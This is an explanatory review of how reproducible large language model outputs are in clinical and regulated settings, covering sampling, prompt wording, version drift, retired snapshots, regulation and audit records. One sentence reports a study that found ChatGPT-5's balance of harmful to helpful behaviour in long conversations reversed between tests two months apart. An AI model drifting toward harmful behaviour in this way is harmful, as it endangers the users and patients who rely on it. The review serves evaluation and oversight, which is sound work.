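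Some of the improvements are questionable. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had "digestive system disease" as its reference label, but the model labelled it a tumour. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma", the model switched to the reference label. This counted as an improvement, although the original answer was medically reasonable. The study also measures average performance, so it does not show how many individual answers changed.

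#### Rephrased questions about bird flu

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, tested repeated and rephrased questions separately. They took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from online discussions and asked each one 30 times. They then wrote five versions of each question, each requesting a different style of reasoning, such as working step by step or comparing possible explanations. They asked each version 30 times as well. The temperature was 1.0 throughout.

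Software converted every answer into a vector and scored how similar the vectors were. Identical answers score 1, but answers with nothing in common still score about 0.5, so scores above 0.9 indicate less similarity than they would if unrelated answers scored 0.

| Comparison | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers to the same question | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Averages of 30 answers to rephrased questions | 0.962 | 0.966 |
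| Single answers to rephrased questions (estimate) | 0.90 | 0.94 |

GPT-5's reported consistency was significantly higher across phrasings than across repeats of one question. But the score across phrasings compares averages of 30 answers, whereas the score across repeats compares single answers. Averaging removes most of the random variation between runs, which raises the score across phrasings.

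The third row is an estimate that puts the two on the same footing. Let r be the similarity between two answers to the same question, and c the similarity between the averages for two phrasings, both before rescaling. If answers vary as much within each phrasing as they did for the original question, the similarity between single answers to different phrasings is about:

c × (r + (1 − r)/30)

For GPT-5, r is 0.864 and c is 0.924, which gives 0.80, or 0.90 after rescaling. By this estimate, both models' answers varied more when questions were rephrased than when they were repeated. Both models were least consistent across phrasings when asked whether H5N1 can spread from person to person. Like BERTScore, these scores do not show whether any answers contradicted each other.

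#### The same symptoms, a different patient

A model's answer may also change with details that should not affect it. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* gave ten model configurations case descriptions that differed only in the patient's demographic details. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. A hospital that tested repeatability by resending the same notes would not detect this bias, because a biased model can still give the same answer each time it receives the same notes.

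### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

Providers offer models under two kinds of name. A dated snapshot, such as claude-3-haiku-20240307, should always refer to the same weights. An alias, such as mistral-large-latest, refers to whichever version the provider currently chooses. Two of the 11 model names in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* were aliases, including "gemini-2.5-pro", which is harder to recognize as one. The researchers saved every response, so others can check their analysis even if the models behind those names change.

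A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Some users cannot choose a snapshot or see which one answered, as with the hospital gateway in Chen and colleagues' study. Consumer websites reveal even less. *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* drew all its responses from such websites within six days in March 2026 to limit the effect of updates, but the weights, routing and sampling settings were not fully observable.

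Missing version details also cause problems when researchers combine studies. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a review of language models in mental health, Zhang (2026) objected that "GPT-4" covered several snapshots that behaved differently. In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed, explaining that they had recorded versions and test dates but could group models only by what the original studies reported.

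A dated snapshot prevents silent updates only until the provider retires it. The eating disorder researchers could not include Claude 3 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 when they compared temperatures of 0 and 0.1, because Anthropic had retired both snapshots. They had collected data from both models as recently as February 2026, and the paper appeared that September.

Half of the cases in that comparison were clear-cut anorexia, and the models almost never varied on them. If all the disagreements were in the ambiguous half, agreement on those cases was about 95%, compared with 97.5% overall.

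Changing the model had a much larger effect. Claude 3 Haiku diagnosed anorexia in 45.6% of the ambiguous cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.9%. Sonnet is a larger model, not a direct successor, but a clinic that had to replace Haiku with Sonnet would have seen far fewer anorexia diagnoses in these cases.

### One medical task across successive versions

*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the same task on GPT-4 on three dates. The interviews came from a Chinese trial of heart scans, whose staff phoned patients a year later. GPT-4 read a transcript of each call and answered five questions: whether the patient was the one speaking, and whether the patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication. It could answer "yes", "no", "uncertain" or "not mentioned". Experienced follow-up staff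 listened to the recordings and set the reference answers.

The table shows results for 321 calls from one hospital, with the same prompt each time. Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" answers that GPT-4 found, and specificity is the share of true "no" answers.

| Date of version | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
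| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

In January 2024, GPT-4 missed about 19% of the true "no" answers, twice as many as in September 2023. By April 2025, its overall agreement had recovered and it identified nearly all the "no" answers, but it missed 8.3% of the "yes" answers, up from 3.9% in September 2023. A trial team looking only at overall agreement would have seen no difference between the September 2023 and April 2025 versions, even though the later one was more than twice as likely to miss a "yes", such as a hospital stay.

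Shi and colleagues do not report repeated runs at each date, so some of the change could be ordinary variation. But a ten-point fall in specificity across hundreds of answers is probably too large for ordinary variation to explain fully.

Smaller studies also found that newer versions can be better at some things and worse at others. In *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, ChatGPT-4o chose the reference treatment for 16 of 23 patients with suspected cervical disease (69.57%) and ChatGPT-5 for 15 (65.22%). ChatGPT-5 did better on precancerous changes but matched the reference on only three of the seven cancer cases, compared with five for ChatGPT-4o. These numbers are too small to show which model is better.

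In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, researchers tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others further from them.

#### Answers that an upgrade breaks

A negative flip is an answer that was right before a model update and wrong after it. Suppose an old model labels 900 of 1,000 notes correctly and a new one labels 920 correctly. Accuracy rises by two percentage points whether the new model corrects 20 labels and adds no errors, or corrects 100 and gets 80 wrong that the old model got right.

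*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. In the second case, the rate is 80 out of 900, or 8.9%. The study found no signal that predicts these flips for every update, so a hospital would have to look for them by running each version several times on notes with known answers.

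The prompt can also affect how many answers a model upgrade breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined this outside medicine, with models that judge search results.

One of the study's two prompts led to far more broken answers than the other in nearly all model families. The rate of broken answers was 6.7% when Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, even though the newer model scored nearly twice as high, and 22.6% when Qwen 3.0 replaced Qwen 2.5. A hospital therefore needs to test a new version with the prompt it uses.

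### What open weights fix

A hospital can protect itself from silent updates and retirement by keeping its own copy of an open model, but not by using one through someone else's service. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through one commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks.

Fixed weights also help researchers work out why results change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of essay scores shifted between model versions, but all the models ran on a hosted platform that could change its software as well as the weights. The study could not determine which of these caused the shift, and notes that doing so would require fixed open weights.

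The serving program, the number format and the GPU can each change the output, even with the same weights and a temperature of zero. The way a program calls the model can also matter. D'Amario and colleagues ran the same weights on the same set-up through two standard functions of one software library, and sometimes got different text and a different answer.

In *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, repeated answers from Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small open model, varied more between sessions than those from several large models, including GPT-4o. Similarity scores were 0.85 to 0.92 for the small model and at least 0.95 for the large ones.

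Shi and colleagues present their fine-tuned version of Qwen2 7B as more robust over time than GPT-4. Their model agreed with the reference on 94.7% of answers for the same 321 calls, but they compare this one score with three scores for GPT-4. The model's weights stay fixed unless someone changes them, but they did not test whether its answers would stay the same on new hardware or software.

### Prompt, version and run effects within one study

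Few studies measure more than one of these effects on the same task. Sarvari and Al-fagih's results allow several comparisons for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge in every row except the last.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Hit rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs) | May 2024 snapshot, example prompt, temperature 0 | 99.2%, 99.4%, 99.5% |
| Temperature, from 0 to the default | August 2024 snapshot, ambiguous prompt | 98.2%, 97.8% |
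| Prompt: ambiguous, example, detailed | August 2024 snapshot, temperature 0 | 98.2%, 99.0%, 99.3% |
| Snapshot: May, August, November 2024 | Detailed prompt, default temperature | 99.3–99.5%, 99.3%, 99.6% |
| Judge, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1 | May 2024 snapshot, detailed prompt, default temperature | 99.3–99.5%, 93.0% |

Changing the prompt shifted the score by 1.1 points, more than changing the temperature or snapshot or repeating the run. Replacing the judge shifted it by about six points. The original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was lenient, and once credited the model with finding a patient's very high body mass index because it had mentioned a related breathing problem. A team that updates its judge between two studies could therefore mistake a change in scoring for a change in the model.

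In Shi and colleagues' study, overall agreement varied more with the model version than with the prompt. It ranged from 86.0% to 87.6% across three prompts, a difference of 1.6 points, but varied by 4.1 points across the three dates in the version test. The comparison is not exact, because the prompt test used all 1,046 calls and the version test used only the 321 from one hospital.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a nonmedical study, found a much larger gap between versions when models reviewed research papers and judged whether to accept them. When the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the instructions or the software's system prompt changed any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions was always between 43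 and 79 points.

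## Whether medical use needs identical output

When a hospital or manufacturer changes a document, a model or a machine, it needs to know which answers changed as a result. Suzuki argues for identical output mainly because it lets a company attribute every difference to the change. Critics reply that a fixed answer can be wrong every time, and that variation is useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

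### Tracing a difference to its cause

When Suzuki moved the deterministic pipeline to a different GPU model, 34 labels changed, all because of the move. A company could send exactly those assessments back to its experts.

The same comparison would be much harder with a commercial service. On short prompts taken from this pipeline, GPT-6 Luna on Azure gave different labels in 6.9% of pairs of runs. At that rate, about 54 of the pipeline's 776 labels would differ between two runs even if nothing had changed. The company might notice an unusually high number of differences after an update, but it could not tell which ones the update had caused.

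Repeated runs can separate the two effects, but it takes many of them. Suppose an assessment comes out as "Satisfied" in 90% of runs before an update and 70% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 62 runs of each version. Doing this for all 776 assessments would take about 96,000 requests. Detecting a change in the overall share of "Satisfied" labels would take far fewer, because every assessment contributes to that estimate. The case for identical output is therefore strongest when someone must account for individual decisions.

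Even then, knowing what caused a difference does not show that it matters. In the GPU test, 30 of the 34 labels changed although the prompts were identical. Correcting a spelling mistake in a document could also change a label to "Not satisfied". With a deterministic system, the manufacturer would know that the correction caused the change. But the two labels may have been almost tied, so that nearly any edit could have changed the result. To find out, the manufacturer would have to try other small edits or sample several answers.

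### What the rules require

No current regulation requires a language model to return identical output, as Suzuki acknowledges. The closest US rules concern electronic records and device manufacturers' quality systems.

Section 11.10 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Controls for closed systems*, requires organizations to validate their electronic record systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. They must also keep a time-stamped audit trail of changes, and a change must not obscure the earlier information.

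Whether "consistent intended performance" requires identical output depends on what the organization intends the system to do. A tool that drafts assessments for an expert to check could word them differently each time and still perform consistently, but a tool meant to regenerate an assessment already on file would need to produce the same wording. Suzuki reads the rule as applying to the expert's recorded judgment, not to the model's draft.

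Section 820.10 of the eCFR, *Requirements for a quality management system*, requires device manufacturers to document a quality system that complies with ISO 13485, an international standard. If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally adulterated. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) introduced this requirement by adopting the standard's 2016 edition to align US rules with those of other regulators.

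According to Suzuki, clause 4.1.6 of the standard requires manufacturers to validate the software in their quality system for its intended use, including when the software changes. Suzuki infers that manufacturers should want identical output because it lets them list the effects of a change. That is a good engineering reason, but a manufacturer could also validate an update by measuring error rates before and after it. A hospital extracting smoking histories for its own records would not normally fall under either US rule.

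The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appears to expect some variation. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the agency's draft guidance for AI-enabled device software, which recommends measuring both repeatability and reproducibility. Measuring them would have little point if the FDA required perfect agreement.

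#### Europe's draft rule for making medicines

The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, requires identical output for some uses of AI. It covers AI in drug manufacturing where it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies only to models that "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". It excludes other models from these critical uses and therefore explicitly excludes large language models.

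A pipeline like Suzuki's would meet the draft's definition of deterministic output but still fall under the ban on language models. The drafters seem to have assumed that the output of such models always varies. For less critical uses, the draft allows language models if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft expects more than identical output. It asks manufacturers to log a confidence score for each classification, where applicable, and to consider marking a result "undecided" when the score is very low. It also accepts that people vary. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it should monitor the operator's consistency as it would in any manual process. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* similarly argues that validation teams can apply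 the principles they already use for variable processes, such as visual inspection, to probabilistic AI systems.

The final version may not include the ban. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sought expert evidence for the guidance at a workshop in summer 2026, described in *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*. According to Suzuki, the drafting group has since discussed allowing generative models under a risk-based approach. EMA minutes (2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date, and the trade press still called the text a draft in November, as in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026).

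### Steady answers that are wrong

In an earlier example, GPT-4o returned the same wrong diagnosis in every run at temperature zero. Han, Shin and colleagues found that a model can also be highly repeatable overall and still perform badly. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), they gave four models 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean medical society. Each model answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1.0.

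The table gives agreement between runs as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Agreement between runs | First answer correct | Most common of 20 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79–0.80 | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.77–0.79 | 43.6% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73–0.76 | 48.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.73–0.75 | 67.0% | 68.1% |

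GPT-4o repeated its answers slightly more often than GPT-5 but was right much less often, so a hospital that chose between them on repeatability alone would have picked the less accurate model.

### What a single fixed answer hides

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making identical output the default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and the paper objects that returning only one hides how uncertain the model was. A label that was slightly more probable than the alternative looks the same as one that was much more probable.

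Reproducibility can mean three things. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that each possible answer keeps appearing at the same rate. For example, a system that answers "yes" to a yes/no question about a clinic note in 70% of runs this month and 70% next month is distributionally reproducible, although two runs will often disagree. Semantic stability means that the meaning or outcome stays the same when the wording changes.

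Joshi and colleagues report that testing a model with one deterministic run can miss rare but dangerous answers. If a model gives a harmful answer with a probability of 1%, greedy decoding will not produce it as long as a safer answer has the most likely next token at every step. 100 sampled runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. This matters if the hospital will use sampling, or if a slightly different note could make greedy decoding produce the harmful answer. Their experiments cover instruction-following, reasoning and safety in general, not clinical work.

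They also concede that bitwise determinism is very useful for debugging, some scientific audits and regression testing (checking that an update has not broken something that used to work). Suzuki's purposes for wanting it are among these.

#### Sampling on purpose

A deterministic system can still be used to estimate a model's uncertainty. On a server that always does its arithmetic in the same order, a hospital could run a note through the model at a temperature of 1 with seeds 1 to 20 and record the answers. The disagreement among them would give an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and the hospital could reproduce all 20 answers next month by repeating the procedure on the same configuration.

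Varying the configuration, as Suzuki suggests, is a weaker test of uncertainty than sampling. If a model gives "present" a probability of 70% and "absent" 30%, their logits are 0.85 apart. In the measurements described earlier, switching GPU models typically moved the gap between the top two logits by only 0.063, so greedy decoding would almost always return "present" on both GPUs. Sampling would return "absent" in about three runs out of ten.

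Accidental variation on a commercial server at temperature zero has the same weakness. It reveals answers that are almost tied but misses other uncertain answers, and its size depends on other users' traffic. The argument in *Stochastic CHAOS* therefore supports planned sampling but gives no reason to leave a server's rounding differences uncontrolled.

### Whether disagreement predicts errors

If answers vary more when a model is wrong, a hospital could use the variation to choose cases for review. Han and colleagues tested this on the ultrasound quizzes with several measures. The simplest is the share of the 20 runs that gave the most common answer. Another uses entropy, which also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread:

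H = −sum_i p_i log2(p_i)

consistency = 1 − H / log2(k)

Here p_i is the share of runs that chose option i, and k is the number of options (five). If 12 runs choose A and 8 choose B, the consistency score is 0.58. If 12 choose A, 4 choose B and 4 choose C, it falls to 0.41, although A has 60% of the runs in both cases.

The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage and combined this with the votes. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 12 × 80 / 20 = 48. If the other 8 choose B with an average confidence of 90%, B scores 36. The combined measure is the higher score, 48.

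The next table shows how well three of these measures separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Share of runs that agree | Stated confidence, first run | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
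| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Disagreement between runs was a useful warning sign for Gemini and GPT-5, and a weaker one for Claude. For GPT-4o it was statistically indistinguishable from chance, because the model often repeated its mistakes. Only the combined measure beat chance for all four models, but with 94 cases its lead over simple agreement is too small to be reliable. Gemini's 95% intervals, for example, were 0.73 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.68 to 0.90 for agreement.

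A hospital should also not assume that an answer is 90% likely to be correct because 18 of 20 runs agree. For Claude, the share of matching runs differed from actual accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. The share can still help rank cases for review.

The diagnostic agent described earlier did better. It was right in 98.9% of the cases where its five diagnoses were most consistent. How well agreement predicts accuracy depends on the model and the task, so a hospital would have to check this on cases with known answers.

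### When majority voting helps

Running a model several times and taking the most common answer also produces a steadier output. In the ultrasound study, 10 runs raised Claude's score from 46 to 52 of the 94 cases, and 20 runs added nothing further. The other three models' scores did not change significantly over 20 runs: GPT-5 gained one case, GPT-4o gained three and Gemini lost two.

Voting makes the most common answer more frequent, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about a clinical note correctly in 60% of independent runs. A majority of five runs is then correct 68% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of runs on another note, a majority of five is correct 32% of the time. If a hospital's notes were split evenly between these two kinds, accuracy would be 50% with or without voting, though voting would take five times as many runs.

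The effect of voting on repeatability also depends on how evenly the model's answers split on a case. The table shows how often two single runs agree and how often two separate votes of five runs each agree.

| Chance that one run gives the more common answer | Two single runs disagree | Two five-run votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% |

Voting across repeated runs removes most of the variation in fairly clear cases but hardly any in close ones. More runs would help, but a near-even split needs a great many. If the vote count were kept, a doctor could at least see when a result was close, such as three to two.

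### Four measures of variation

Shyr and colleagues offer a more general way to report variation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 1B on 608 cases, made up of 518 questions from US medical licensing exams and 90 patients with rare diseases that had been difficult to diagnose. They used five prompts that asked for different styles of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses or updating probabilities as new evidence arrived.

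The framework has four measures:

| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the answers | Average similarity between pairs of runs | Similarity between the average answers to each prompt |
| Token probabilities | Average uncertainty about the next token | Difference in average uncertainty between prompts |

The scores for meaning work as in the bird flu study described earlier, and have the same weakness when they compare prompts.

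For token probabilities, the researchers calculate the entropy at each step over the 30 most likely tokens, average it over the whole answer and over all runs, and convert it to a score:

internal repeatability = 1 − average entropy / log2(30)

In the earlier radiology example at T = 1, the labels had probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Their entropy is 1.28 bits, so this one step would score 0.74, compared with 1 if one label were certain.

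This measure records how uncertain the model was at each step, which affects how likely its output is to vary. Despite its name, it does not compare runs with each other. The version for different prompts compares only the amount of uncertainty, so it gives a perfect score of 1 if one prompt leaves the model uncertain between two heart diseases and another leaves it equally uncertain between two lung diseases. A hospital that wants to know whether diagnoses change would still have to compare the diagnoses.

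GPT-4's answers were most alike in meaning when the prompt asked for probabilistic reasoning. For all three models, scores differed less between prompts on the rare-disease patients than on the exam questions. Answers from Llama, by far the smallest model, were the most consistent in meaning across prompts. The researchers suggest that its small size may make it less sensitive to wording, but they did not measure its accuracy, and a model that gave vague answers to everything would also score well.

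When GPT-4 answered the exam questions, its repeatability scores did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect cases with four of the five prompts. With the prompt for intuitive reasoning, correct cases had higher internal repeatability. The physicians' judgments of accuracy came from an earlier study of GPT-4's answers, not from these 100 runs, which could have hidden a real link between repeatability and accuracy.

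This finding seems to conflict with the ultrasound results, where agreement did predict accuracy for three models. A likely reason is that the ultrasound study compared the chosen options, while Shyr and colleagues compared whole explanations. Two explanations can be very similar but end in different diagnoses. When the answer is a short label, agreement on that label is the more useful measure.

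### How much a test can prove

A test in which nothing changes still leaves room for some variation. If a share p of all prompts would change their label in a test, the chance that none of n randomly chosen prompts does so is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For Suzuki's 70 prompts, this gives the 4.2% limit mentioned earlier. If more than 4.2% of prompts were unstable, the chance of finding none in 70 would be less than 5%. A hospital would need 299 prompts with no change to lower the limit to 1%. The limit applies only to similar prompts and the same number of runs.

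The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Suzuki's 70 prompts came from 49 combinations of device and requirement, because some combinations appeared in more than one length. If the repeats added no new information, the limit would be 5.9%.

Runs on the same patient overlap even more. Suppose researchers run a model ten times on each of 20 notes and find that 80% of the 200 answers are correct. If the model tends to get the same notes right every time, the answers contain much less information than 200 separate patients would. A standard correction divides the number of answers by:

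1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per note and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 8.2, so the 200 answers are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to 16. Even an unlimited number of runs on these notes would equal only 25 independent answers, so adding patients helps far more than adding runs.

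Ignoring this can produce a false finding. If a second model scored 70% on a different set of 20 notes, the ten-point difference would be statistically significant in a test that treated each model's 200 answers as independent. After the correction, the difference is well within the range of chance.

The same caution applies to the large totals in published studies. The 912,000 outputs in Shyr and colleagues' study came from 608 cases, and each model's 10,000 answers in Chen and colleagues' lung disease study came from 100 notes. To avoid overstating the precision of the commercial tests, Suzuki calculated margins of error by resampling prompts together with all their runs. For GPT-6 Luna on Azure, the 13.7% pairwise disagreement on labels had a 95% interval of 8.6% to 19.7%.

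### What a usable record contains

People on both sides of the argument want good records. The table combines requirements from the US rule on electronic records and the European draft with lessons from Suzuki's tests.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full prompt as sent, and the source documents | A template can insert something that changes, such as the date |
| Exact model version and the route used to reach it | Claude Haiku 4.5 varied more through one route than another |
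| Settings requested, and whether the service accepted them | Some services reject or ignore a temperature of 0 |
| For a local model, the serving software, its settings and the GPU model | Each of these can change the output |
| Raw output, and any changes software made to it | The user may see something different from what the model wrote |
| Failed requests and retries | Leaving them out can make a system look more reliable |
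| Who reviewed the output, when, and what they decided | The person's decision is what affects the patient or product |
| Later corrections, with the original kept | An auditor needs to see both |

Displayed output can differ substantially from raw output. In one run of 776 assessments, Suzuki's software removed 41 quotations that it could not find in the cited passages. This left 32 assessments with no quotation, and the software changed their labels to "Cannot determine". A log of the model's output alone would have contained 32 labels that no expert saw.

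The record should also include failures. During the commercial tests, 78 requests failed because an account ran out of credit, and Suzuki resent them. These failures are not evidence of how the model behaves, unlike the 39 responses mentioned earlier that reached the output limit without readable JSON.

To detect tampering, software can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Suzuki's system includes each entry's hash in the next entry, so changing an old record breaks the chain. The organization must also keep the original text, because it cannot be recovered from the hash. The system's list of components covers models, libraries and settings but not its own source code. An organization that copied this design would need to record the code version too, since a change to how the software extracts text could alter every later step.

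In a research paper, the same details belong in the methods section, along with the number of patients, the number of runs per patient and the method of counting agreement. A paper that reports only "temperature 0" leaves out whether the service accepted the setting and whether anyone repeated the requests.

Records must also outlast the systems that produced them. European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implantable devices, but providers may retire a hosted model with a few months' notice. An organization that archives its own model and software can rerun old requests for longer, but only while it still has a suitable GPU. Suzuki recommends listing which assessments change when new hardware replaces the old.
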